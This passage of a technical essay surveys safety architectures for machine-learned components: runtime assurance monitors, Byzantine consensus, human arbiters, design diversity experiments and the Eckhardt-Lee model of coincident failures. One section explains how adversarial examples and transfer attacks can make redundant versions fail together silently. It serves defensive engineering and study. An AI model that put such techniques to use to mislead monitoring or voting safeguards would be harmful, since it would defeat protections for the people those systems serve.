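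| Active-monitor | A monitor blocks or flags invalid outputs | Simple checks can miss a plausible wrong output |
| Backup | The main component detects its own failure and hands over | Learned models have limited ability to detect their own errors |
| Runtime assurance | A trusted monitor switches to a trusted alternative | Engineers need a precise rule for when to switch |
| Value overriding | A worst-case value replaces an uncertain estimate | The model may be confident and wrong |
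| Function modification | A fixed rule adjusts the output, for example by enlarging the box around a detected obstacle | The rule cannot help if the model misses the obstacle |
| Input partitioning | Separate channels handle different inputs | Each channel must be right on its own share |

Runtime assurance is attractive because engineers can concentrate on the monitor and the alternative, and meet less demanding requirements for the complex component. For the most critical functions, Fenn and colleagues give three conditions for relaxing those requirements: the learned component must still reach a moderate level of assurance, the monitor must detect all of its failures in all operating conditions, and no failure of the learned component may disable the monitor. The kind of isolation Nesti and colleagues used can in principle meet the third condition, but Fenn and colleagues are unsure that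 anyone can meet the first two.

Detecting every failure is especially hard in perception. Sensors on the pendulum measure its angles, so a short formula is enough to detect a problem, but no sensor directly measures whether the track is clear. Many methods for recognising unfamiliar images are themselves learned models, and verifying a learned monitor may be as hard as verifying the network it monitors. Runtime assurance therefore suits control problems better than perception problems, unless a simple sensor can measure the hazard directly.

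### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed a hybrid version of it, which Fenn and colleagues analyse as an example of input partitioning. Several neural networks produce the advice for most situations. A lookup table, which stores the advice for each combination of inputs, covers those where the networks performed poorly during development. A checking function determines which part of the input space each input falls in and sends it to the networks or the table.

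This architecture resembles Simplex, but the table is not a backup for the networks. Each channel alone handles its share of the inputs, so there is no second answer to compare with the first. If a channel fails, the aircraft loses advice in the situations that channel covers.

Fenn and colleagues object that such a backup must be a full equivalent of the network. Engineers have to show that the checking function uses the table exactly where the networks and the table diverge, that the two are consistent elsewhere, and that the table is correct against the specification of the whole function. A table that meets these demands could do the entire job without the networks. The reason to add them in ACAS Xu is that they need much less memory and power than the table. The hybrid may be worth building for that reason, but Fenn and colleagues conclude that it does not reduce how rigorously engineers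 must verify the networks.

The objection is persuasive for input partitioning. ACAS Xu is an easy case because engineers can write out the right advice as a table, and Damour and colleagues could use formal verification to check consistency. Nobody could write a table of every possible camera frame. But the objection does not apply to every fallback. In Simplex, the fallback only has to keep the system safe, so the train's fallback can brake even if it cannot recognise a branch. Fenn and colleagues accept that this kind of "limp home" capability may be enough in some settings, depending partly on how often the system has to use it. On the square track, Jäger and colleagues' robot moved at almost exactly its fallback's speed.

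### Agreement among machines that may fail arbitrarily

Engineers who cannot build a trusted monitor or fallback might instead require several machines to agree before any of them acts. DeVadoss and Artzt propose doing this with *Byzantine fault tolerance*, a family of methods from distributed computing. A component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different answers to different recipients.

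Let $N$ be the number of replicas, which are the machines that take part, and let $f$ be the number of faulty ones that the system must tolerate. The methods need $N \geq 3f + 1$. With exactly $3f + 1$ replicas, an output becomes final when $2f + 1$ of them, a *quorum*, endorse it. The system cannot wait for more, because the $f$ faulty replicas may never answer. Any two quorums have at least

$$2(2f+1) - (3f+1) = f + 1$$

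members in common. At most $f$ of these are faulty, so at least one correct replica belongs to both. A correct replica endorses only one output per decision, so two quorums can never endorse different outputs. Tolerating one fault takes four replicas, three of which must agree, and tolerating two takes seven, with five in agreement.

A simple majority vote needs only three versions to outvote one, provided that a trusted voter receives every output directly. The fourth replica is the price of doing without that voter. The best-known protocol, Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, works in rounds:

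1. One replica, the leader, proposes an output to the others.
2. The replicas tell each other which proposal they received.
3. A replica that has seen a quorum of matching messages announces that it is ready to commit.
4. When it has received a quorum of these announcements, it treats the output as final.

If the leader fails, the others choose a new one and try again. The protocol guarantees that no two correct replicas settle on different outputs, and that they eventually reach a decision. A train cannot wait indefinitely for that decision, so the design would still need a deadline after which the brakes come on.

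Neither guarantee ensures that the output is right. If three of four versions have learned the same mistake, they will agree on it and the protocol will make it final. DeVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds once a single flaw affects more than $f$ replicas, and that replicas with a shared bias can consistently agree on a bad decision. They recommend diverse designs and training data as a remedy, so the protection depends on how differently the versions fail.

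Learned models also fit the theory awkwardly because two well-trained models can differ on a hard case without either having malfunctioned, whereas correct copies of an ordinary program produce the same output from the same input. If four versions split two against two, neither answer has a quorum. DeVadoss and Artzt suggest translating outputs into a small set of commands, such as "brake" and "continue", which makes agreement more likely but does not prevent a split.

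In one of their examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object as a plastic bag, one classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. They present this as the system correctly outvoting a mistaken module, but the votes would be the same if the object were a person and the other four modules were mistaken. A rule that slows the car on any such disagreement would delay it slightly but avoid the worse error of hitting a person.

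DeVadoss and Artzt place human review above the consensus. The machines would refer high-risk decisions to a person when time permits, and would hand over to a person or a safe mode if they could not agree or detected an anomaly. The paper reports no experiments. The extra replica and rounds of messages seem most worthwhile where no central component can be trusted, as in a group of drones from different owners or a system an attacker may have partly taken over. Inside a single train, a small, well-verified voter is probably the better choice.

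### A monitor and a supervisor around an AI component

Engineers who work on functional safety, the discipline behind emergency shutdown systems, have their own way of surrounding an AI component with protection. A technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, TR 5469, suggests three options: a conventional backup, limits on what the AI may do, and redundant models with a voter. A later extension adds a monitor and a human supervisor. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, describe how the combined pattern works:

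1. An input guard checks that the incoming data are complete, in range and in the right format.
2. One or more AI systems process the data, and a voter combines their outputs.
3. A monitor watches for unfamiliar inputs and unusual behaviour inside the models.
4. The monitor alerts a human supervisor, who can override the AI's output.

Flehmig and colleagues apply this to ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen, which can leak into a confined space on board and ignite at concentrations above 4%. An emergency shutdown, which uses no AI, closes the valves automatically when sensors detect that level. Because a shutdown is costly and disruptive, the AI system forecasts how a leak will spread so that operators can increase ventilation or slow the refuelling before one is needed.

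Here, the operators act before the simple machine does. This order is possible because a leak gives them minutes to decide and the shutdown works whether or not they act. The AI only advises, so a bad forecast can lead to a needless precaution or a missed chance to prevent a shutdown, but it cannot block the shutdown itself. The AI and the shutdown system share sensors, so a failed sensor could affect both.

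Seven small neural networks first estimate the leak rate from 10 seconds of sensor readings, and a statistical model then forecasts the hydrogen concentration at each point, with a margin of uncertainty. On test data, the average error was about 2.5 percentage points, which is large compared with the danger threshold of 4%, although the displayed uncertainty should make operators more careful. The networks also badly underestimated the most severe leaks, which were rare in the training data, so the forecast is too low when the danger is greatest. Averaging the seven networks does not solve this, because they were all trained on the same data.

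The results support the forecasting method more than the safety pattern around it. The data came from 32 experiments and simulations in a simple channel, and Flehmig and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. The input guard and the monitor still need a concrete implementation, and the tests did not include operators. The separation between the AI and the emergency shutdown is sound, though, and limits the harm if any of the newer parts fail.

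### Choosing who arbitrates first

Fenn and colleagues call for a framework for judging whether an architecture suits a given system. Until one exists, five questions can help decide whether a person or a machine should arbitrate first. These questions organise the considerations above and have not been tested as a method.

1. How much time is there? Engineers should compare the time before harm becomes unavoidable with the time a person needs to notice the case, understand it and act, using slow responses and not the average. If there is enough time, a person can settle disputed cases herself. If not, a machine must act first. Some systems need both, as with the hydrogen leak, where operators have minutes to take precautions but the shutdown has to be immediate.

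2. Is there a safe state? If the system can stop and stay stopped, as a train usually can, a fixed default will do, and the person can then take as long as she needs. If it has to keep moving, it needs a fallback controller, and engineers have to work out from which states that controller can recover.

3. Can people undo the action? A train can start again after a needless stop, so one dissenting version may be enough to trigger the brakes. A one-way switch, like the one to the Shuttle's backup software, calls for stronger evidence. If an irreversible action can wait without harm, the system should hold it until a person approves.

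4. Can engineers write a simple rule for when the system is still safe, and measure what the rule needs without using the learned model? If so, Simplex can protect even against silent failures, as far as the rule covers the hazard. If not, comparing versions may be the best available warning, and silent failures remain. If engineers can write a conventional program that does the whole job, they should ask what the AI adds.

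5. How many cases can people review? If 3% of cases are disputed, 1,000 medical scans a day lead to 30 reviews. A camera that takes 10 frames a second leads to more than 1,000 an hour, which no supervisor could examine one by one. The system would have to group frames from the same event, or let the default stand without review.

The answers can also rule out every design. If a decision is due in seconds, no safe state exists, and nobody can write a simple rule for staying safe, then a person would respond too late and a fallback would have nothing reliable to act on. Agreement between versions would be the only protection, and it fails when the versions make the same mistake. Engineers then have to change the task, for example by lowering the speed until there is time to stop, or by keeping the AI in an advisory role.

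## Building versions that fail on different cases

Builders can reduce the risk of silent failure by building versions that fail on different cases, but experiments since the 1980s show that this is hard. Versions written by separate teams, in different programming languages or by different suppliers have all failed together more often than chance would predict.

### What builders can vary

The driverless train's three models came from three teams, but all receive images from the same camera. Anything versions share can cause a coincident failure. In the table, a model family is a group of models with the same basic design, and a learning method is the procedure that turns examples into a model.

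| What differs | Shared cause it can remove | Shared cause that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A wrong label or a missing kind of obstacle in one dataset | Obstacles too rare to appear in any dataset |
| Sensors | A dirty lens or a blind spot | Fog or darkness that affects every sensor |
| Model family | Weaknesses of one design | Mistakes in the data that every design learns from |
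| Learning method | Errors typical of one way of generalising from examples | The same mistakes in the data |
| Supplier | One company's tools, private data and habits | Public data and base models that several companies use |
| Specification | An ambiguous or mistaken sentence in one document | A hazard that nobody thought to include |

Separating the training data leaves each model with less to learn from. Machida noted in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (2019) that a small difference in training data can greatly change a model's behaviour, but that developers normally use all the data they have to build the best model they can. If each of the train's three teams gets its own third of the images, the models' mistakes will probably overlap less, but each model will probably make more of them.

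Builders can also vary the sensor input. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System*, a web page from Machida's research group, describes three ways to combine two cameras and two models in a vehicle. Both models can use the same image, one model can process an image from each camera, or each model can have its own camera. The most reliable arrangement depends on how much the errors overlap between the models and between the cameras, so builders have to measure both overlaps.

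Using a different vendor for each version may remove fewer shared failures than it appears to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public data, adapt the same base models and test against the same benchmarks.

Specifications are the hardest part to make independent, since all the versions must do the same job. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two early attempts. One team wrote two specifications independently and used mathematical techniques to check that they were consistent. Another project used three specification languages, but one person wrote all three specifications, so a single misunderstanding could have ended up in every one.

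### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. They knew of no earlier experiment that had tested this properly. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It produces 241 results for each case, including the launch decision.

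The students could not discuss the work with each other, and they emailed any questions about the specification. Each received 15 worked examples. A finished program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the test would not filter out the same faults from all of them. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted 28th program.

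Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

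Avizienis and some of his former students objected that a stricter development process would have given a different result. It might have reduced the overlap in failures, since most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience and followed no set method. Knight and Leveson replied that this was conjecture and needed experimental support. Their result still shows that isolating the teams does not by itself make failures independent.

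### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, replaced the students with AI coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them write, run and correct code. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case test and were then tested on a million random cases.

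Let $T$ be the number of cases and $p_i$ the proportion on which program $i$ fails. If the programs failed independently, the expected number of cases with a coincident failure would be

$$\mu = T\left[1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)\right]$$

The product is the probability that no program fails, and the sum is the probability that exactly one does. For the 48 programs, $\mu$ is about 115. The actual number was 429, which is 29 standard deviations higher.

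Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, the circle whose diameter is the longest side is smaller and also contains them. The faulty programs could therefore report that the points did not fit when they did. Changing the programming language did not help, because the mistake was in the method. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

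A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which let programs measure an angle in two ways. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to treat almost equal numbers as equal, so the two can give different results in near-ties. The students' programs had similar weaknesses. Ron and colleagues cite a later analysis that traced most of the coincident failures in the 1986 experiment to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

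Redundancy still reduced failures. The team formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Arithmetic on these figures suggests why. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures. Another 18 each failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and the results fit the assumption that all 18 made the circle mistake and failed on the same 419 cases. On that assumption, the average of 387 failures consists of about 157 from the shared mistake and 230 from other mistakes. Voting removed nearly all of the 230, because two correct programs can outvote one faulty one. It only reduced the 157 to about 131, because 31% of the groups contain at least two programs with the shared mistake.

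A voter that escalated every disagreement would have done much better on these cases. On the same assumption, only 5% of the groups consist entirely of programs with the circle mistake. In the rest, at least one program would have given a different result, so the voter would have sent the case to the arbiter. The study covers only one specification and one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so these proportions may not apply elsewhere.

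Builders can also use disagreement to find gaps in a specification before the system enters service. In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) describes building five versions of a drawing application from one specification with AI help. When a user reduced a colour's saturation to zero and raised it again, two versions restored the original colour and two turned it red. The specification had not covered this case, so he corrected it. He found that most such gaps appear as soon as a second version can be compared with the first. The five versions were far from independent, since one developer built them all and they shared some code. Comparing them also could not reveal a requirement that was clear but wrong.

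### Measuring independence in AI-written code

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) developed a method that works across many problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 language models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt, and kept the programs that passed three basic tests.

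The method first compares failures in pairs of programs. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of the $T$ tests for a problem, chance alone predicts $F_iF_j/T$ shared failures. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures on average. If they share five, the excess is about 4.3 standard deviations, and this is the pair's score. A score of 0 means the overlap matches chance. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, which are harder inputs such as the largest a problem allows.

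The calculation of chance assumes that every test is equally difficult, which is not true. The score therefore includes both failures from shared misunderstandings and failures on tests that are hard for every version. This distinction matters little to a safety engineer, because both lead to coincident failures.

The team then measured how much the overlap reduces the benefit of voting. It defined *redundancy effectiveness* as

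$$\frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{single}}}$$

where $R_{\text{single}}$ is the average reliability of one program, $R_{\text{vote}}$ the reliability of the group when it votes, and $R_{\text{independent}}$ what the group would achieve if its members failed independently. Reliability is the proportion of problems on which every test passes. Suppose single programs average 0.88, and independent failures would raise a group of three to 0.96. If the group actually reaches 0.92, it has gained half of what was available, and its effectiveness is 0.5.

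Across all groups of three, the measured effectiveness was 0.43. Groups of five reached only 0.44, so adding versions did not bring them closer to independence. The choice of model mattered most:

| What the three programs had in common or varied | Same in all three | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Choosing the models carefully helped more. Programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, reached 0.59 in groups of three. But the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97 for reliability with voting, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, so voting would not have improved reliability for a builder who already knew the best model.

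Test results can also make programs look more different than they are. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying fault, which was using totals such as the size of a grid to answer a question about how its cells were arranged. A slightly different set of tests could have made these programs fail together.

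### Image classifiers with different designs

Engineers can read and correct the programs that AI or students wrote in these experiments, but they can't check the train's versions for a wrong formula this way, because those versions are learned models. Machida did some of the early work on how such models' errors overlap, using 2,520 test images of Belgian traffic signs in 62 classes. His main neural network misclassified 5.2% of them. He then tried three ways of adding variety: different learning methods, different neural network designs, and a single network given each original image along with shifted, rotated and noisy copies.

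| What differed | All outputs right | All outputs wrong | Some right, some wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three learning methods | 80.9% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Three neural network designs | 87.3% | 2.5% | 10.2% |
| Four copies of each image, one network | 65.8% | 3.5% | 30.7% |

The three network designs did best, with the fewest disputes and the fewest images that every version got wrong. Altering the images needs only one model, but it would have sent almost a third of them to the arbiter. The rate of silent failure would be at most the figure in the third column, because with 62 classes, versions that are all wrong may still give different answers.

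A less accurate model can still be useful. The simplest of the three networks made nearly twice as many errors overall as the main one, but it recognised all 45 stop signs, while the main network missed three. Forty-five images are too few to rely on, but the result shows why builders should compare errors on the dangerous cases as well as overall accuracy.

Machida also tested models on handwritten digits, and a majority vote among three learning methods did worse than the best model alone. The two weaker models were wrong together more often than they corrected the best one. He concluded that diverse models are mainly useful for detecting errors, with the system discarding the result or alerting a higher-level component whenever the models disagree.

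### Language models that share mistakes

Evidence about larger models comes mostly from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

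Versions will probably share some wrong answers, because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. In a test of 15 models on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

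Using models from different suppliers gives limited protection against shared errors. In the larger dataset, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than models from different developers, after allowing for other similarities. But one pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models from different suppliers also make similar errors when predicting future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, whereas the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

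These studies measure agreement in different ways. Suppose two models each miss 10 of 100 questions. Six of the missed questions are the same, and the models give the same wrong answer on five of them. Kim and colleagues divide by the questions both models missed, which gives 5 out of 6, or 83%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides by the questions at least one model missed, which gives 5 out of 14, or 36%. A voter that compares the two models would fail silently on 5 of the 100 questions. If there are only two possible outputs, such as "clear" and "blocked", two wrong versions always agree, so every shared error is a silent failure.

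Researchers still disagree about whether more capable models share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found that they do, even after accounting for developer and design, and Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in more recent models, which were tested on judging which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as those of two Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07. The experiment did not identify the cause. One possibility is that accurate models make their few remaining mistakes on the most misleading questions, or on questions where the answer key is wrong.

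Other results show the opposite trend. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, programs from stronger models had less in common with other models' programs. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two models that performed best on its 62 tasks, but an average correlation of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. The trend probably depends on the task and the measure, so a builder cannot assume that stronger models share either more or fewer errors than weaker ones.

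Capable models may still be the safer choice even if they agree more often when wrong. If two weak models are both wrong on 10% of cases and agree on half of those, 5% of cases fail silently. If two strong models are both wrong on 3% of cases and agree on nine-tenths of those, 2.7% fail silently.

Results for pairs also do not show how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 suppliers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs. The percentage is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but any three models from the pool would all be wrong on at least those problems. Their answers could still differ, since a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, and a voter that escalates disagreements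 would then catch some of these shared failures.

Giving copies of one model different instructions is simpler than using several models, but it has not worked well. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned different problem-solving strategies to copies of a model in a mathematics competition and concluded that this did not fix their shared errors. Mixing model families is more promising. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% answers correctly, while a group of mostly GPT models with an average of 81% fails because nearly all of them make the same error.

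### Inputs designed to mislead several versions

The shared failures described so far have been accidental, but someone who wants the train to miss an obstacle could search for an image that makes the versions fail together. An *adversarial example* is an input with small changes chosen to make a model give the wrong output. Machida cites a case in which changing one pixel in a picture of a red traffic light made a model classify it as green with over 90% confidence.

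The attacker may not need access to the train's models. They can obtain a similar model, alter an image step by step until that model fails, then use the image against the train. This is called *adversarial transfer*, when an input crafted against one model also misleads another. It can happen because models trained on similar data tend to rely on similar patterns. If the input misleads all three versions in the same way, the failure is silent.

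Random testing reveals little about the risk that an attacker will make several versions fail together. Three versions might all fail on only one image in a million, but an attacker can search for that image, or adjust another image until it misleads several models at once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that every learned model in a group is exposed to transferable attacks and to misleading examples planted in their shared training data.

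Giving the versions different types of sensor makes it harder for an attacker to fool them all. A pattern painted on an obstacle might mislead every model that uses the camera, but it would not normally change the distance a rangefinder measures, so the attacker would have to deceive the rangefinder as well. How often an attack on one model also fools another depends on the pair, so builders should craft attacks against each version and count how often the others fail on the same inputs.

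### Checking a claim that versions are independent

A supplier who offers several "independent" versions should be able to support the claim. A reviewer can work through these checks:

1. List what the versions share. The list should cover training data, base models, sensors, specifications and the tests that developers used to improve the models. If the supplier does not know whether two versions have something in common, the reviewer should assume they do.

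2. Compare failures case by case. Different code, designs or company names are not evidence that failures differ. The reviewer needs each version's results on the same cases, and the number of coincident failures to expect by chance.

3. Measure the whole group as well as pairs. If three versions each fail on 10% of cases and every pair fails together on 2%, all three might fail together on 2% of cases or on none.

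4. Test the difficult cases separately. For the train, these would include snow, darkness and unusual obstacles. An average over ordinary daylight images could hide a large overlap in the conditions where a failure is most likely.

5. Trace a sample of failures to their causes. Versions that fail on different test cases may have the same fault.

6. Compare the group with its best member. An improvement over the average version may only show that some versions are poor.

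7. Include deliberate attacks if anyone could have a motive to cause a failure.

8. Check that the number of tests can support the claim. If a million random cases produce no coincident failure, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

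## Calculating how often the versions and the arbiter fail together

The formula for triplicated modules gives a majority of three versions a failure rate of about 0.03% if each version fails on 1% of demands. It assumes that versions fail independently, which the experiments with students and coding agents rule out. Designers therefore need a calculation that allows for versions tending to fail on the same demands. The standard calculation dates from 1985 and can be extended to include a person who settles disputed cases.

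### Why separate development does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, illustrate the problem with two coins. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another set each lands tails with probability 0.6. Someone picks the conditions at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails in 25% of tosses. The actual probability is

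$$0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.26$$

Neither coin influences the other. They land tails together slightly too often because the same conditions affect both.

With software, the demand plays the part of the conditions. Let $\theta(x)$ be the *difficulty* of a demand $x$, meaning the probability that a version built by a given process fails on it. The probability refers to all the versions that the process might produce. If 100 teams built obstacle detectors in the same way and 20 of the detectors missed a branch in fog, the difficulty of that branch would be about 0.2. The result then takes four steps:

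1. Pick a demand $X$ at random, with each demand as likely as it is in service. One version fails on it with probability $p = E[\theta(X)]$, the average difficulty.
2. Now fix the demand. The teams worked separately, so the failure of one version on $x$ does not change the probability that another fails on it. Both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$.
3. Average this over all demands. Two versions fail together with probability $E[\theta(X)^2]$.
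4. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the probability that the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. Variance is never negative, so two versions built by the same process fail together at least that often on average. The two probabilities are equal only if every demand is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

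Low failure rates don't remove the problem, because the variance depends on how unevenly the failures are spread across inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail. The average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote then needs 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion inputs, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures gives five. Eckhardt and Lee invented this distribution of failures because they had no measurements.

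Adding versions can make a majority vote worse. If a demand has a difficulty of 0.6, a majority vote of three versions fails on it with probability 0.648, and a majority vote of five fails with probability 0.683. In another illustration, the best number of versions was seven.

### Three versions and 100,000 demands

Suppose that 5% of the train's demands are hard, perhaps because of fog or darkness. Each of three versions fails on a hard demand with probability 0.2 and never fails on the others, so each fails on 1% of demands overall. All three fail on a hard demand with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$, exactly two with probability $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 = 0.096$, and exactly one with probability $3 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.384$. Among 100,000 demands, 5,000 are hard, which gives these averages:

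| Versions that fail | Demands | Under a majority vote | If disputes go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97,560 | Right | Right |
| One | 1,920 | Right | The person decides |
| Two | 480 | Wrong | The person decides |
| Three | 40 | Wrong | Silent failure |

The majority is wrong on 520 demands, or 0.52%, which is about half the failure rate of a single version but 17 times the rate the independence formula gives. The gap is wider for silent failures. All three versions fail on 0.04% of demands, or 400 times the one in a million the formula gives.

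A version's overall failure rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well a group of three will do. In every row of the next table, each version fails on 1% of demands, and only the concentration of the failures changes. The last column gives the share of disputed demands on which the majority is wrong.

| Hard demands | Chance that a version fails on one | Majority wrong | Disputed | All three fail | Majority wrong, among disputed |
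|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.03% | 2.97% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.28% | 2.7% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.52% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.25% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% | None disputed |

As the failures concentrate on fewer demands, disputes become rarer and silent failures more common. A low rate of disagreement alone is not enough to tell whether the versions are good or share their mistakes.

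### When a person improves on the vote

Eckhardt and Lee deliberately left a human arbiter out of their model. They accepted that a system could pass a detected failure to a "higher authority", but cautiously assumed that this authority could not cope with the loss of a critical function. This assumption may be right for an aircraft in flight, but a stopped train can wait for its supervisor to respond.

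Let $h$ be the probability that she decides wrongly on a disputed demand. In the example, 2.4% of demands reach her and 0.04% fail silently, so the whole system fails with probability

$$0.0004 + 0.024h$$

If the supervisor never errs, the system's failure rate is 0.04%. If she errs on 10% of disputed demands, it is 0.28%, about half the failure rate of the majority vote. Setting the expression equal to the vote's failure rate of 0.0052 gives $h = 0.2$, so escalation is better than the vote only if she errs on fewer than 20% of disputed demands. Above 40%, the system fails more often than a single version on its own.

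The break-even point is 20% because the majority is wrong on 480 of the 2,400 disputed demands. It equals the failure probability of a single version on a hard demand, and would stay at 20% if hard demands were twice as common. When difficulty takes many values, the break-even point is an average that gives more weight to the demands that cause more disputes:

$$h^* = \frac{E[\theta^2(1-\theta)]}{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}$$

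A designer can also check the arbiter by counting how often she is right when she overrules the majority. If she errs on 20% of disputed demands, however the versions split, she corrects 384 of the majority's 480 errors and overturns 384 of its 1,920 right answers. Exactly half of her interventions are then right, and she makes as many errors as the majority vote would alone. If fewer than half were right, the majority vote alone would make fewer errors.

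For simplicity, these calculations assume only two possible outputs, so three wrong versions always agree. The percentages also cover only demands, which are a tiny share of what a train's camera records. The versions may also disagree on frames of clear track, and these disagreements could easily make up most of the supervisor's work.

### Versions that find different demands hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to versions built by the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend it to versions built by different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If method A gives difficulties $\theta_A(x)$ and method B gives $\theta_B(x)$, both versions fail on a particular demand with probability $\theta_A(x)\theta_B(x)$. Averaging over demands gives

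$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because a covariance can be negative, unlike a variance, two versions can in theory fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

In the train example, suppose that each method finds 5% of demands hard and produces versions that fail on a fifth of those. How often two versions fail together depends on how many demands are hard for both methods:

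| Demands hard for both methods | Both versions fail |
|---|---|
| 5% (the same demands) | 0.2% |
| 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.25% (the overlap expected by chance) | 0.01% |
| None | 0% |

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that there seemed to be no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had calculated a positive correlation for Knight and Leveson's experimental programs and a negative one for a second set, from an experiment with deliberately planted errors that the 2001 review calls rather contrived. Even so, versions built by different methods will usually have difficulty with somewhat different demands, and any such difference reduces coincident failures below Eckhardt and Lee's figure if the versions are as reliable as before.

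That last condition matters because an unusual method may also be a bad one. Suppose the demands that are hardest for method B differ from those that are hardest for method A, but B's versions still fail on a quarter of the demands that are hard for A. One version from each method would then fail together on 0.25% of demands, which is worse than the 0.2% for two versions built by method A.

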